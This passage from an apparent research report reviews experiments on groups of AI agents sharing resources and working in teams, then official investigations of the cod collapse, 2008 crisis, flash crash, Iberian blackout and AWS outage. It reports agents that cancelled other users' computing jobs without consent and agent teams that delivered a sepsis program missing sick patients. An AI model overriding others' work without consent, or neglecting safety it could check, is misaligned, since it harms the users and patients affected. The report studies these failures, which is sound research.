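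Many of these agents seem to have failed because they didn't understand how much they could safely catch. Models that were better at calculating this amount survived longer. Agents also survived four months longer on average when they were given one extra sentence, warning that stocks would fall if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues intended the warning to prompt a moral question, "What if everybody does that?", but it also saved the agents from working out the safe amount. Agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22 per cent more than those that could.

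*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. The lake always lasted 12 months with GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini always emptied it in the first month. In mixed groups, a single GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished at first but cut back after the others objected, and the lake survived every time. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake survived in one of three runs, and with three, it was always emptied in the first month.

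More capable agents can still ruin a shared resource if one of them has more power than the rest. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts a game from an experiment with people. Four agents draw on a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120. In one version the agents are equal. In another, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In a third, a "king" also chooses last but can take everything that remains. For six of the eleven models, the table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds, with five runs per cell.

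| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

A king can always ruin the pool alone, but he can save it only if the other three don't take too much. If they take no more than $60 in total from a full pool, he can keep it full by limiting what he takes. If each takes the maximum of $30, the remaining $30 grows to $60, and they can take all of it in the next round. Across the eleven models, pools failed sooner where the leader took a larger share (a correlation of −0.86). Someone in control could therefore probably have prevented many of these collapses.

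Leaders can also help. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) let GovSim agents elect a leader based on a proposed fishing policy, which the others could ignore. Elected leadership increased survival time by 129 per cent.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write their own laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under them. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and starved if its savings ran out. When fish were plentiful, 75 per cent of groups with laws finished without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of groups without them, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28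 units, exactly enough for four agents. No group without laws finished that version without a death from starvation, and 2.5 per cent of groups with laws did.

The agents in this study understood the arithmetic and proposed laws to expel a member, but only 1.6 per cent of those laws passed when the ballot named the member to be expelled. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the success rate to just 15 per cent, so voting was not the only obstacle. A starting reserve of 100 units raised it to 27.5 per cent, and nearly all of the successful groups survived with all five members.

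### One agent for each user

Many people may soon have AI agents that share calendars, budgets and computers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving a group of users in this situation. In the first, one agent, the coordinator, acted for all the users. In the second, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. The study covered 77 scenarios and five models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Qwen3.8-max.

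The scenarios came from four settings. In one, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers need their code tested and merged before a deadline. In a third, patients need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, so each new booking displaces a routine one. The table gives average results for the two Claude models.

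| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

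In the fourth setting, a group shares a food order or a booking and one member makes a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The teams failed for different reasons in each setting. In the computing budget setting, fewer agents acted as the group grew. In Sonnet 5 teams, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. Agents could also stop each other's jobs, so one agent could rearrange much of the night's work. GPT and Qwen agents often did this without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, even though agents cancelled some users' work without consent.

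At the clinic, Opus 5 teams often had the information they needed. When facts about a patient arrived over several calls and the patient missed the deadline, at least one agent knew all the facts by the end in 80 per cent of cases. Messaging lowered these teams' success rate. On the same scenarios, agents succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time when they could message each other, and 81 per cent when they couldn't but could read shared patient notes.

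In the group orders, someone almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often checked out before the message reached it, partly because of a fault in the messaging software. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of the orders met the request, compared with 46 per cent when they were rerun without this change.

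Other simple changes also closed much of the gap. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results of the Claude teams sharing a computing budget, even when the lead could only give advice. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams rose to 95.3 per cent when every agent was told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on facts from other callers and book before ending the call. That was better than the coordinator, which had not received the same instructions. So dividing work among agents need not make the results worse. But each remedy needs someone who can appoint a lead, instruct every agent or change the software. Paliskara and colleagues point out that shared systems that develop on their own may have no such person.

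### Problems outside everyone's task

Teams can also do badly when all the agents work for the same user. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked five Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight coders. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even with no false alarms, treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

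The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and saving patients, and teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

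Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group acts less because others could act. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it missed sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. The researchers then estimated how much better each arrangement did than the ordinary team, first across all runs and then among runs that were alike on these three measures.

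| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught, in points | The same, after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The single agent's advantage almost disappears in the last column, as one would expect if teams did worse because nobody checked the whole program. The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any part of it. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped in another way, by making the coders more cautious in their own parts. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The benefit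 of the group chat varied between models and was not statistically significant overall.

These figures don't prove the explanation. The model that read the transcripts had each program's results, which may have influenced its findings. A successful repair is also nearly the same thing as a good result, so it will account for much of the gap whatever caused the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams again did worse, but the same three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one, at 3 points.

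"Diffusion of responsibility" may also be too human a term for what happened. The coders may have just been following their instructions, as developers train models to do, since each was told to build one part while the single agent was told to build the whole program. But the coders could all edit files in a shared workspace, so any of them could in principle have tested and repaired the program. The team therefore had several possible controllers by the prevention test, yet it often delivered a harmful program. This is direct evidence that capable agents don't necessarily prevent a harm when they have the power to.

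### Copies that make the same mistake

A group of copies can fail even when each member has good information and a reason to do something different. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and a last chance to run it on one of two servers. Server A could handle six jobs and server B two, so eight of the nine could finish. All the agents read the same record showing that A, which had been out of service, was working again, but they could not see each other's choices.

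With four of the five models, nearly every agent chose A, so six jobs finished and B stood idle. This was not an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to B while the others stayed at A would have been certain to finish, instead of having a six in nine chance. The agents were copies reading identical instructions, so whatever led one to choose A led the others to choose it too. With the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, too many agents chose B, and on average fewer than five jobs finished. The average would have been 7.4 if each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74 per cent.

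Telling two of the models how many agents were competing did not solve the problem, but adding an unexplained random number to each agent's instructions helped two of the four models in the main comparison. When all nine numbers were different, groups of GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average, up from 6. When all nine agents saw the same number, the average fell to 5.12, because whole groups sometimes moved to B together.

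Shared habits are more dangerous when agents check each other's work. Suppose one answer in five is wrong, and a checker approves every right answer and one in ten of the wrong ones. An answer approved by one checker has a 1 in 41 chance of being wrong. If three independent checkers approve it, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,000. If the three are copies that always miss the same errors, the chance stays at 1 in 41, although a person reading the results sees three approvals in both cases.

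Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, cites a study of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The largest and most accurate models made the most similar errors. Human reviewers and rule-based checks are therefore useful even if they make more mistakes than the models, as long as they make different ones.

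### Patterns that no agent started with

Groups can also develop preferences that their members don't have. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. Each agent picked one of ten letters, gaining points if its partner picked the same one and losing points otherwise. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings but was not told that it belonged to a larger population. With three of the four models, the whole population settled on one letter after about 15 rounds.

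Some letters won much more often than others, although agents based on two of the models showed no significant preference among the ten letters before their first meeting. The researchers traced the cause in a simpler game with two letters, M and Q. The agents favoured neither letter in their first two meetings. But after one pair of mismatches, an agent picked M next 85 per cent of the time, while after the same history with the letters swapped, it picked Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small differences like this made M more common, which gave agents more successful meetings with M to remember.

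Testing one agent on its own would have missed this bias. Nobody was in control by the intent and command tests, since no agent aimed at a common letter and none directed the others. Once a convention was established, a large enough minority that always used another letter could overturn it. The size needed depended on the model and the letter. The choice of letter is harmless, and the experiment doesn't show how often groups drift towards anything that matters.

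Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a social network of 500 users who could post, repost and follow each other. They created the users with GPT-4o-mini, based on real respondents to an American election survey. About 92 per cent of follower links were between users on the same political side. The most-followed tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of the reposts. More partisan users attracted slightly more followers, but the correlation was weak (0.11).

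This study supports the claim that social media becomes polarised without a recommendation algorithm, but not the claim that it becomes unequal, although people sometimes cite it for both. In the basic version, half of each user's feed consisted of popular posts from people they didn't follow, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. When the researchers replaced these with the most recent posts, the political division remained, but inequality fell sharply, from 0.83 to 0.51 on the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone has the same number of followers and 1 means that one user has them all. Even the polarisation may partly reflect how the model plays an American partisan, since every user's description included political views.

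### Wording, stakes and newer models

Small changes in wording can reverse these results. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishing game but changed the story to rubbish piling up in a shared house. GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake in a month, now lasted all 12 months in every run. The agents sometimes proposed taking turns, which they never did when fishing, perhaps because the text they learned from often describes people sharing chores that way. In Rehm's study, one sentence of framing could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. An experiment with one set of instructions is weak evidence of how a model would behave under another.

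The stakes are also simulated, so an agent that starves in Rehm's lake loses nothing. Models are trained on a lot of text about overfishing and the tragedy of the commons, so some may recognise the lesson they are expected to apply. The sepsis and clinic tasks are more realistic because they resemble work that companies could give to agents now, but no patients were at risk.

Simulations of people with AI agents provide weaker evidence about real people than about the AI models used. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulation with 13,835 users that tested three ways of getting people to engage with verified news. The researchers compared one of these, adding more news to the feed, with a study of real people and found an effect in the same direction. This match is encouraging, but one result isn't enough to validate a simulation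 of a whole society.

Results also go out of date quickly. The models that emptied the lake in 2024 were obsolete within two years, and several later ones manage a simple commons without difficulty. But newer models don't improve at everything. The most capable model in the sepsis study had the widest gap between one agent and a team, and the newest models in the server experiment still crowded onto one machine. Testing a single agent doesn't show a company how fifty copies of it will behave when deployed together.

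## Official investigations of real failures

Unlike experimenters, investigators of a real disaster have only one case, and must judge from records what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. But the people they study had real power and had jobs or money at stake, which a laboratory can't reproduce. Unusually detailed investigations cover failures in a fishery, the financial system, a futures market, a power grid and a computing service. In all five, the result of the prevention test depends heavily on which point in the events one applies it to.

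### The northern cod

The northern cod stock off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland supported fishing towns for centuries. Foreign trawlers pushed the yearly catch to about 810,000 tonnes in 1968, and the stock then shrank. In 1977 Canada took control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles, which covered most of the stock's range. From then on, its fisheries minister set a quota each year, aiming to let boats take a little under a fifth of the fishable cod.

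That required knowing how many cod there were. Government scientists relied on research surveys and on the catch rates of commercial trawlers. Catch rates stayed high while the stock declined, because the remaining fish gathered in dense shoals and crews got better at finding them. If there are half as many fish as the scientists believe, a quota meant to take a fifth of the stock will take two-fifths. Inshore fishers, who set traps near the coast and waited for the cod to arrive, complained during the 1980s that their catches were falling.

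In early 1989 the scientists revised their estimates and advised that meeting the usual target now required a cod quota of about 125,000 tonnes. The minister cut the quota from 266,000 tonnes to 235,000. A review panel under Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University in Newfoundland, reported in 1990 that boats had been taking cod at at least twice the intended rate, and that the scientists had been overconfident. The quota for 1991 was still 190,000 tonnes. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, at first for two years, and about 30,000 people lost their work. The closure lasted until 2024, when the government allowed a commercial catch of 18,000 tonnes.

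Nobody wanted the cod to disappear. The minister set the total catch and could close the fishery at any time, so he was in control by the prevention test, even though he didn't direct individual boats. Until 1989 he lacked accurate information. After that he had a warning from his own scientists, but acting on it would have immediately put people out of work in towns with few other jobs, for an uncertain benefit years away.

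It is less clear how late he could still have saved the stock. The biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing explained the collapse, while others think unusually cold water also killed many cod. If the cold was a major cause, a cut in 1989 might have left more fish without preventing the closure. Either way, the fishery collapsed despite having the kind of coercion that Hardin recommended for a commons.

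### The financial crisis of 2008

American house prices peaked in 2006, and more and more people with risky mortgages stopped paying. Banks had bundled these loans into securities and sold them around the world, so lenders couldn't tell which institutions would bear the losses. On 15 September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Investors were already pulling money out of funds they had thought were as safe as bank deposits.

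Congress created the ten-member Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the 2008 financial crisis. The commission reported in January 2011 that households had lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth and about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure. Its six Democratic appointees concluded that "this financial crisis was avoidable" and blamed reckless lending, heavy borrowing by banks, poor risk management and weak supervision. Their main example was the Federal Reserve, which alone had the power to set prudent standards for mortgage lending but did not issue strong rules until 2008.

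The four Republican appointees dissented. Three of them, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, pointed out that banks had failed and housing bubbles had burst in European countries with quite different regulations, so American regulation could not be the main explanation. They listed ten causes, beginning with a large inflow of cheap credit from abroad. The fourth, Peter Wallison, thought the crisis would not have happened without US government policies that encouraged lending to people with poor credit.

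The European comparison is a good argument against blaming American regulators for the whole crisis, but the Federal Reserve might still have made it much smaller by stopping the worst mortgages. Nobody intended the crash or directed the banks. Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup, said in 2007 that as long as the music was playing, his bank had to get up and dance. A bank that stopped making risky loans on its own would mostly have lost business to its rivals.

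Calling the crisis avoidable also doesn't mean that any one institution could have avoided it, just as no single household could have prevented the death of the polluted lake. The majority's report makes a strong case that regulators, bankers and credit-rating agencies could together have avoided the crisis. Experts still dispute whether the Federal Reserve could have done so alone, even in the last days before Lehman failed. Its officials said they had no legal power to rescue Lehman because the bank lacked enough collateral. The economist Laurence Ball, in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), argued that it had enough.

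### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in a few minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, the two federal market regulators traced the fall to 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against falling share prices. Its computer program kept selling at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

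High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. Many firms had meanwhile stopped trading shares, so some of the remaining orders went through at prices as low as a cent and as high as $100,000.

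In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records that identified every account trading the futures contract. They found that the high-frequency traders did not change their usual behaviour as prices fell. These firms never held many contracts for long, so they could not absorb a large sale. The researchers concluded that the firms had not caused the crash.

Five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made other traders think prices were about to fall. This is called spoofing. American officials said his orders had contributed to the crash, although the 2010 report had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

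His conviction proves that he broke the law, but he could have done so without affecting the crash. According to the regulators' complaint, he switched off his spoofing program at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. He had also spoofed on many other days when no crash followed. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the day's trading in a 2017 paper. They thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash, and pointed to the fund's sale in an already unsettled market.

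The crash might not have happened without the fund's sale, in which case the fund could have prevented it by selling more slowly. But the fund had no way of knowing that, and the exchange's owner objected that the sale was only 1.3 per cent of the day's trading in the contract. Removing either Sarao or the fund would still have left a market where sellers could overwhelm buyers within seconds.

### The Iberian blackout

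At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Estimates of the number of people affected range from 47 million to nearly 60 million, and some places had no electricity for 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors and finds no single root cause.

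The problem in the 2025 Iberian blackout was high voltage. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that voltage tends to rise when power lines carry little current. Operators limit it with equipment that absorbs reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. Each plant that shuts down because of high voltage raises the voltage further for the others, since the lines then carry less current and any reactive power the plant was absorbing stays in the grid.

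Half an hour before the blackout, power flows across the grid began to swing back and forth. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, followed the procedure it had agreed with its French counterpart. It cut exports and reconnected idle lines, which stopped the swings but raised the voltage. It also ordered another gas or coal plant to start, which takes about 90 minutes. By 12:32 the voltage was within limits and the grid looked stable.

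| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada shuts down, cutting off 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz shut down, cutting off 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces shut down, cutting off 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
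| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Only 27 seconds passed between the Granada shutdown and complete separation. The grid's automatic defences worked as intended, but they were designed for a shortage of power. They disconnected customers, which pushed the voltage up further, although Bialek reports that blocking this step would not have prevented the blackout.

Spain had plenty of equipment that could have lowered the voltage. According to the panel's figures in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Morão, 2026), conventional power stations in the south of the country could have absorbed about 1,000 more units of reactive power at 12:33:00, and disconnected reactors (coils built for this purpose) another 2,700. The Granada shutdown had removed only 165. But responsibility for this equipment was spread among many organisations, and none of them could activate it all within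 seconds.

| Equipment | Who ran it | Why it did not hold the voltage down |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants | Hundreds of owners | They absorbed a fixed share of their output, whatever the voltage. Red Eléctrica could ask for a different setting, but only by email and some days ahead |
| Conventional power stations | The large electricity companies | The rules required the right level only 75 per cent of the time, with no standard for speed and no working penalty |
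| Reactors | Red Eléctrica | Staff had disconnected some of them during the swings and had to switch them back by hand |
| Safety switches at power plants | Plant owners | Many shut the plant down at a lower voltage than the rules allowed |

Spain's rules for voltage control dated from 2000. They provided for fines, but according to Morão the responsible body had never worked out the amounts. A revision had waited four years for approval. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that Red Eléctrica had noticed that wind and solar plants were not helping with voltage and was waiting for the regulator, the CNMC, to change the rules. The CNMC approved the revision shortly after the blackout. Its head denies having shelved the revision and maintains that the existing means of control were sufficient.

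Portugal offers a partial test of whether better rules would have helped. Its grid operator sends voltage settings directly to solar plants larger than one megawatt, and no Portuguese plant shut down during the 78 seconds in which Spanish plants were failing. The Portuguese grid went down only when Spain's collapse caused it to fail. This is good evidence that the Portuguese system works, but not the proof Morão takes it to be, because it comes from a single event, the two grids differ in other ways, and the first shutdowns were in Spain.

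Nobody intended the blackout. Red Eléctrica was in charge of the system and gave instructions to the power plants, but it was too slow once the cascade had begun. No person could have stopped the cascade in 27 seconds. Even the 11 minutes between the end of the swings and the Granada shutdown were shorter than the 15 to 30 minutes that a standard safety analysis takes.

Several actors had more control over the outcome earlier. The evening before the blackout, one of the plants scheduled to control voltage became unavailable, and Red Eléctrica decided not to replace it. That left ten or eleven plants controlling voltage, the fewest of the year so far. Running more would have been unpopular, because each displaces cheaper renewable power, and the annual cost of such interventions had risen from €240 million in 2019 to €1.2 billion in 2024. One more plant may not have been enough to prevent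 the blackout. The regulator could have ordered the rule change years before, and according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

### The Amazon Web Services outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault hit its data centres in northern Virginia. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*, thousands of sites and apps, including Signal, Snapchat and Amazon's own shop, crashed or slowed down over the next 15 hours.

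AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the cause. DynamoDB is a database that many customers and many of AWS's other services use. To reach it, a computer looks up its address in a directory. One program regularly writes a new plan for this directory, and three copies of a second program apply the plans. AWS runs three copies so that the others can continue if one fails.

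That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the main address, another copy had installed a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its own older one. The faster copy then deleted all outdated plans, including the one now in use, and DynamoDB's address disappeared. The deletion also left the directory in a state that none of the three copies could repair.

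Engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and restored the address after about two and a half hours, but by then the system that starts new virtual computers for customers had lost contact with many of its physical machines. It tried to reconnect to them all at once, which took so long that the new connections expired before it had finished. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Later, automatic health checks removed working equipment from service because its network settings had not yet arrived, until engineers switched off these automatic removals.

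AWS owned every part of this chain and could have fixed the fault beforehand, so it was in control by the prevention test, although it didn't know the fault existed. Afterwards it turned off the automation for DynamoDB's addresses worldwide until it could fix the fault. AWS could decide this alone, whereas a comparable correction in Spain needed a regulator, a grid operator and hundreds of plant owners.

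Signal and Snapchat could not have prevented the fault, but AWS customers can reduce their exposure. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies during the outage. heise online's *AWS Outage* calls the database a single point of failure. AWS built it, but nobody decided that so many unrelated services should depend on it. That dependence grew out of thousands of separate purchases, each of which may have made sense for the buyer.

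### Controllers that did not act in time

Nobody intended any of the five failures. They differ in how much time people had to react and who had the power to do so.

| Case | Time in which the damage spread | Did anyone direct the parts? | Could one actor have prevented it? | What that actor lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern cod | Years | The minister set the total catch | Yes, the minister, with an early enough cut | Information until 1989, then will |
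| 2008 crisis | About two years | No | Disputed; the Federal Reserve is the likeliest candidate | Mainly will |
| Flash crash | Minutes | No | Perhaps the fund, by selling more slowly | Any way of knowing |
| Iberian blackout | Under 30 seconds | Red Eléctrica, too slowly | Nobody during the cascade; perhaps Red Eléctrica or the regulator earlier | Speed, and before that some urgency |
| AWS outage | Moments at first, then hours | AWS | Yes, AWS | Knowledge of the fault |

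The cod case bears most directly on whether an intelligent agent would necessarily step in. The minister had legal power, expert advice and three years, and still allowed most of the fishing to continue. More intelligence might have helped before 1989, when the estimates were wrong. After that, the obstacle was how much harm a cut in fishing would do and who would bear it.

When a failure spreads in seconds, people can prevent it only by preparing for it. The pause at the futures exchange worked because someone had written the rule before the crash. In Spain, engineers could have automated the reactors before the blackout, as France has done with about half of its own. So although nobody was in control during the 27 seconds of the blackout, it is doubtful that this was also the case in the years before it.

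The fast failures were also the easiest to reverse. Share prices recovered within the hour, and the grid and AWS were working again within about a day. These failures caused real losses, but only the cod collapse clearly meets this report's definition of catastrophe, with the financial crisis a strong candidate. Both developed over years, under regulators who could have acted. Five famous cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support the idea that the worst failures happen too fast for anyone to stop.

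### Hindsight

Every inquiry starts from a known disaster and works backwards, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in 1975 by giving people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and telling some of them how it had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when asked to judge as if they didn't know it.

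*The Iberian Blackout* (2025), an engineering analysis, raises this problem in its subtitle, with the question of whether the blackout was a black swan (something nobody could have expected) or a gray rhino (an obvious danger that people ignored). Spain had recorded unstable voltage, a sign of danger, on 31 January, 19 March, and 22 and 24 April of the same year. But the grid survived all four days, so an operator who saw the same signs on 28 April, the day of the blackout, had some reason to expect it to survive again. As in Watts's model of cascades, the shock that causes a collapse may look just like the harmless ones before it.

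To judge a warning fairly, investigators need to count how often it appeared without a disaster. They also need to judge people by what they knew at the time. By that standard, the cod scientists deserve some sympathy for their early estimates. The ministers of 1989 to 1991 deserve less, because they had the corrected estimates.

### Naming a culprit or spreading the blame

Inquiries also have to serve people who want answers, including courts, which need a defendant, and companies that have lost money, which need someone to sue. After the blackout, the oil companies Repsol and Moeve announced claims of €175 million and €50 million respectively. *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout* (González, 2026) reports that the difficulty was working out whom to claim from. This pressure favours explanations that blame a single culprit. Sarao fitted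 such an explanation well because he was a lone trader who had certainly broken the law.

Organisations that took part in a failure have the opposite incentive, to say that everything contributed, so that nobody in particular has to pay. The blackout panel wrote that it did not intend to assign liability, and its two leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect. But ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists an expert from Red Eléctrica and three from the CNMC among the panel's members, and the panel had to agree on the text.

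Each party has also produced or paid for its own account. Red Eléctrica (2025) reported that its own network's defence systems had worked as planned, and recommended requiring all power plants to control voltage. Two of the large electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, sponsored EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). The only detailed account of the AWS outage comes from AWS, whose policy is to publish such a summary after any major failure. The Pragmatic Engineer noted that the summary did not explain why recovery took so long. One news site blamed the departure of experienced staff, a cause that a company is unlikely to disclose.

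The CNMC enforces the voltage rules and was also responsible for updating them. In April 2026 it began opening cases against companies across the industry. CNMC (2026) stated that the suspected breaches did not in themselves make those companies the cause of the blackout, which had many origins. González wrote that the CNMC had chosen to "lump everyone together" because conclusive evidence of liability was hard to find. Cándido reports in *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout* that Red Eléctrica's president accused the CNMC of a conflict of interest.

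The penalties so far are small. In early December 2026 the CNMC was preparing its first fines, for minor breaches and capped at €600,000 each, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) counts only three cases in the most serious category, including those against Iberdrola and Redeia, the parent company of Red Eléctrica. In October, Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that the regulator was leaving Red Eléctrica's case until last.

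One party may have been able to prevent a failure that had no single cause, though "no single cause" is easy to misread as "no one could have prevented it". If a blackout needs five conditions and a different party controls each, any one of the five could have prevented it alone. In the case of the polluted lake, no single household could have prevented the pollution. A long list of contributing factors may therefore mean that several parties each had control over whether the failure happened.

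To tell which situation they face, investigators have to estimate what would have happened without each factor. The blackout panel did this for some factors. It tested larger reserves and also simulated a grid with more inertia, which heavy spinning generators provide. It found that this grid would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe, although many commentators had blamed Spain for lacking inertia.

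## Historical disputes over structure and blame

Historians have argued for generations about whether disasters such as the fall of Rome and the outbreak of war in 1914 came from the people in charge or from the situation those people faced. They can't rerun these events and change one factor at a time, as engineers could in simulations of the Iberian blackout. A similar dispute is going on about climate change.

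### Why societies collapse

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter gave the best-known structural explanation of collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He defined collapse as a sudden, large loss of complexity, including ranks, specialised jobs and central institutions. *Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter, 2006) attributes complexity to successful problem solving. For example, a society that raises an army against raiders then needs tax collectors to fund it and clerks to supervise the collectors. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* explains that societies make the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more resources.

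Suppose a kingdom builds forts that each use 10 units of grain a year. The first protects harvests worth 40 units, the second 20, the third 10 and the fourth 5. Each fort makes the kingdom safer, but the fourth uses twice as much grain as it saves. Later spending may add nothing, since a state whose enemies have grown stronger must pay for more soldiers just to keep what it has. Eventually the state has no reserves for an emergency, and its taxpayers may be better off without it.

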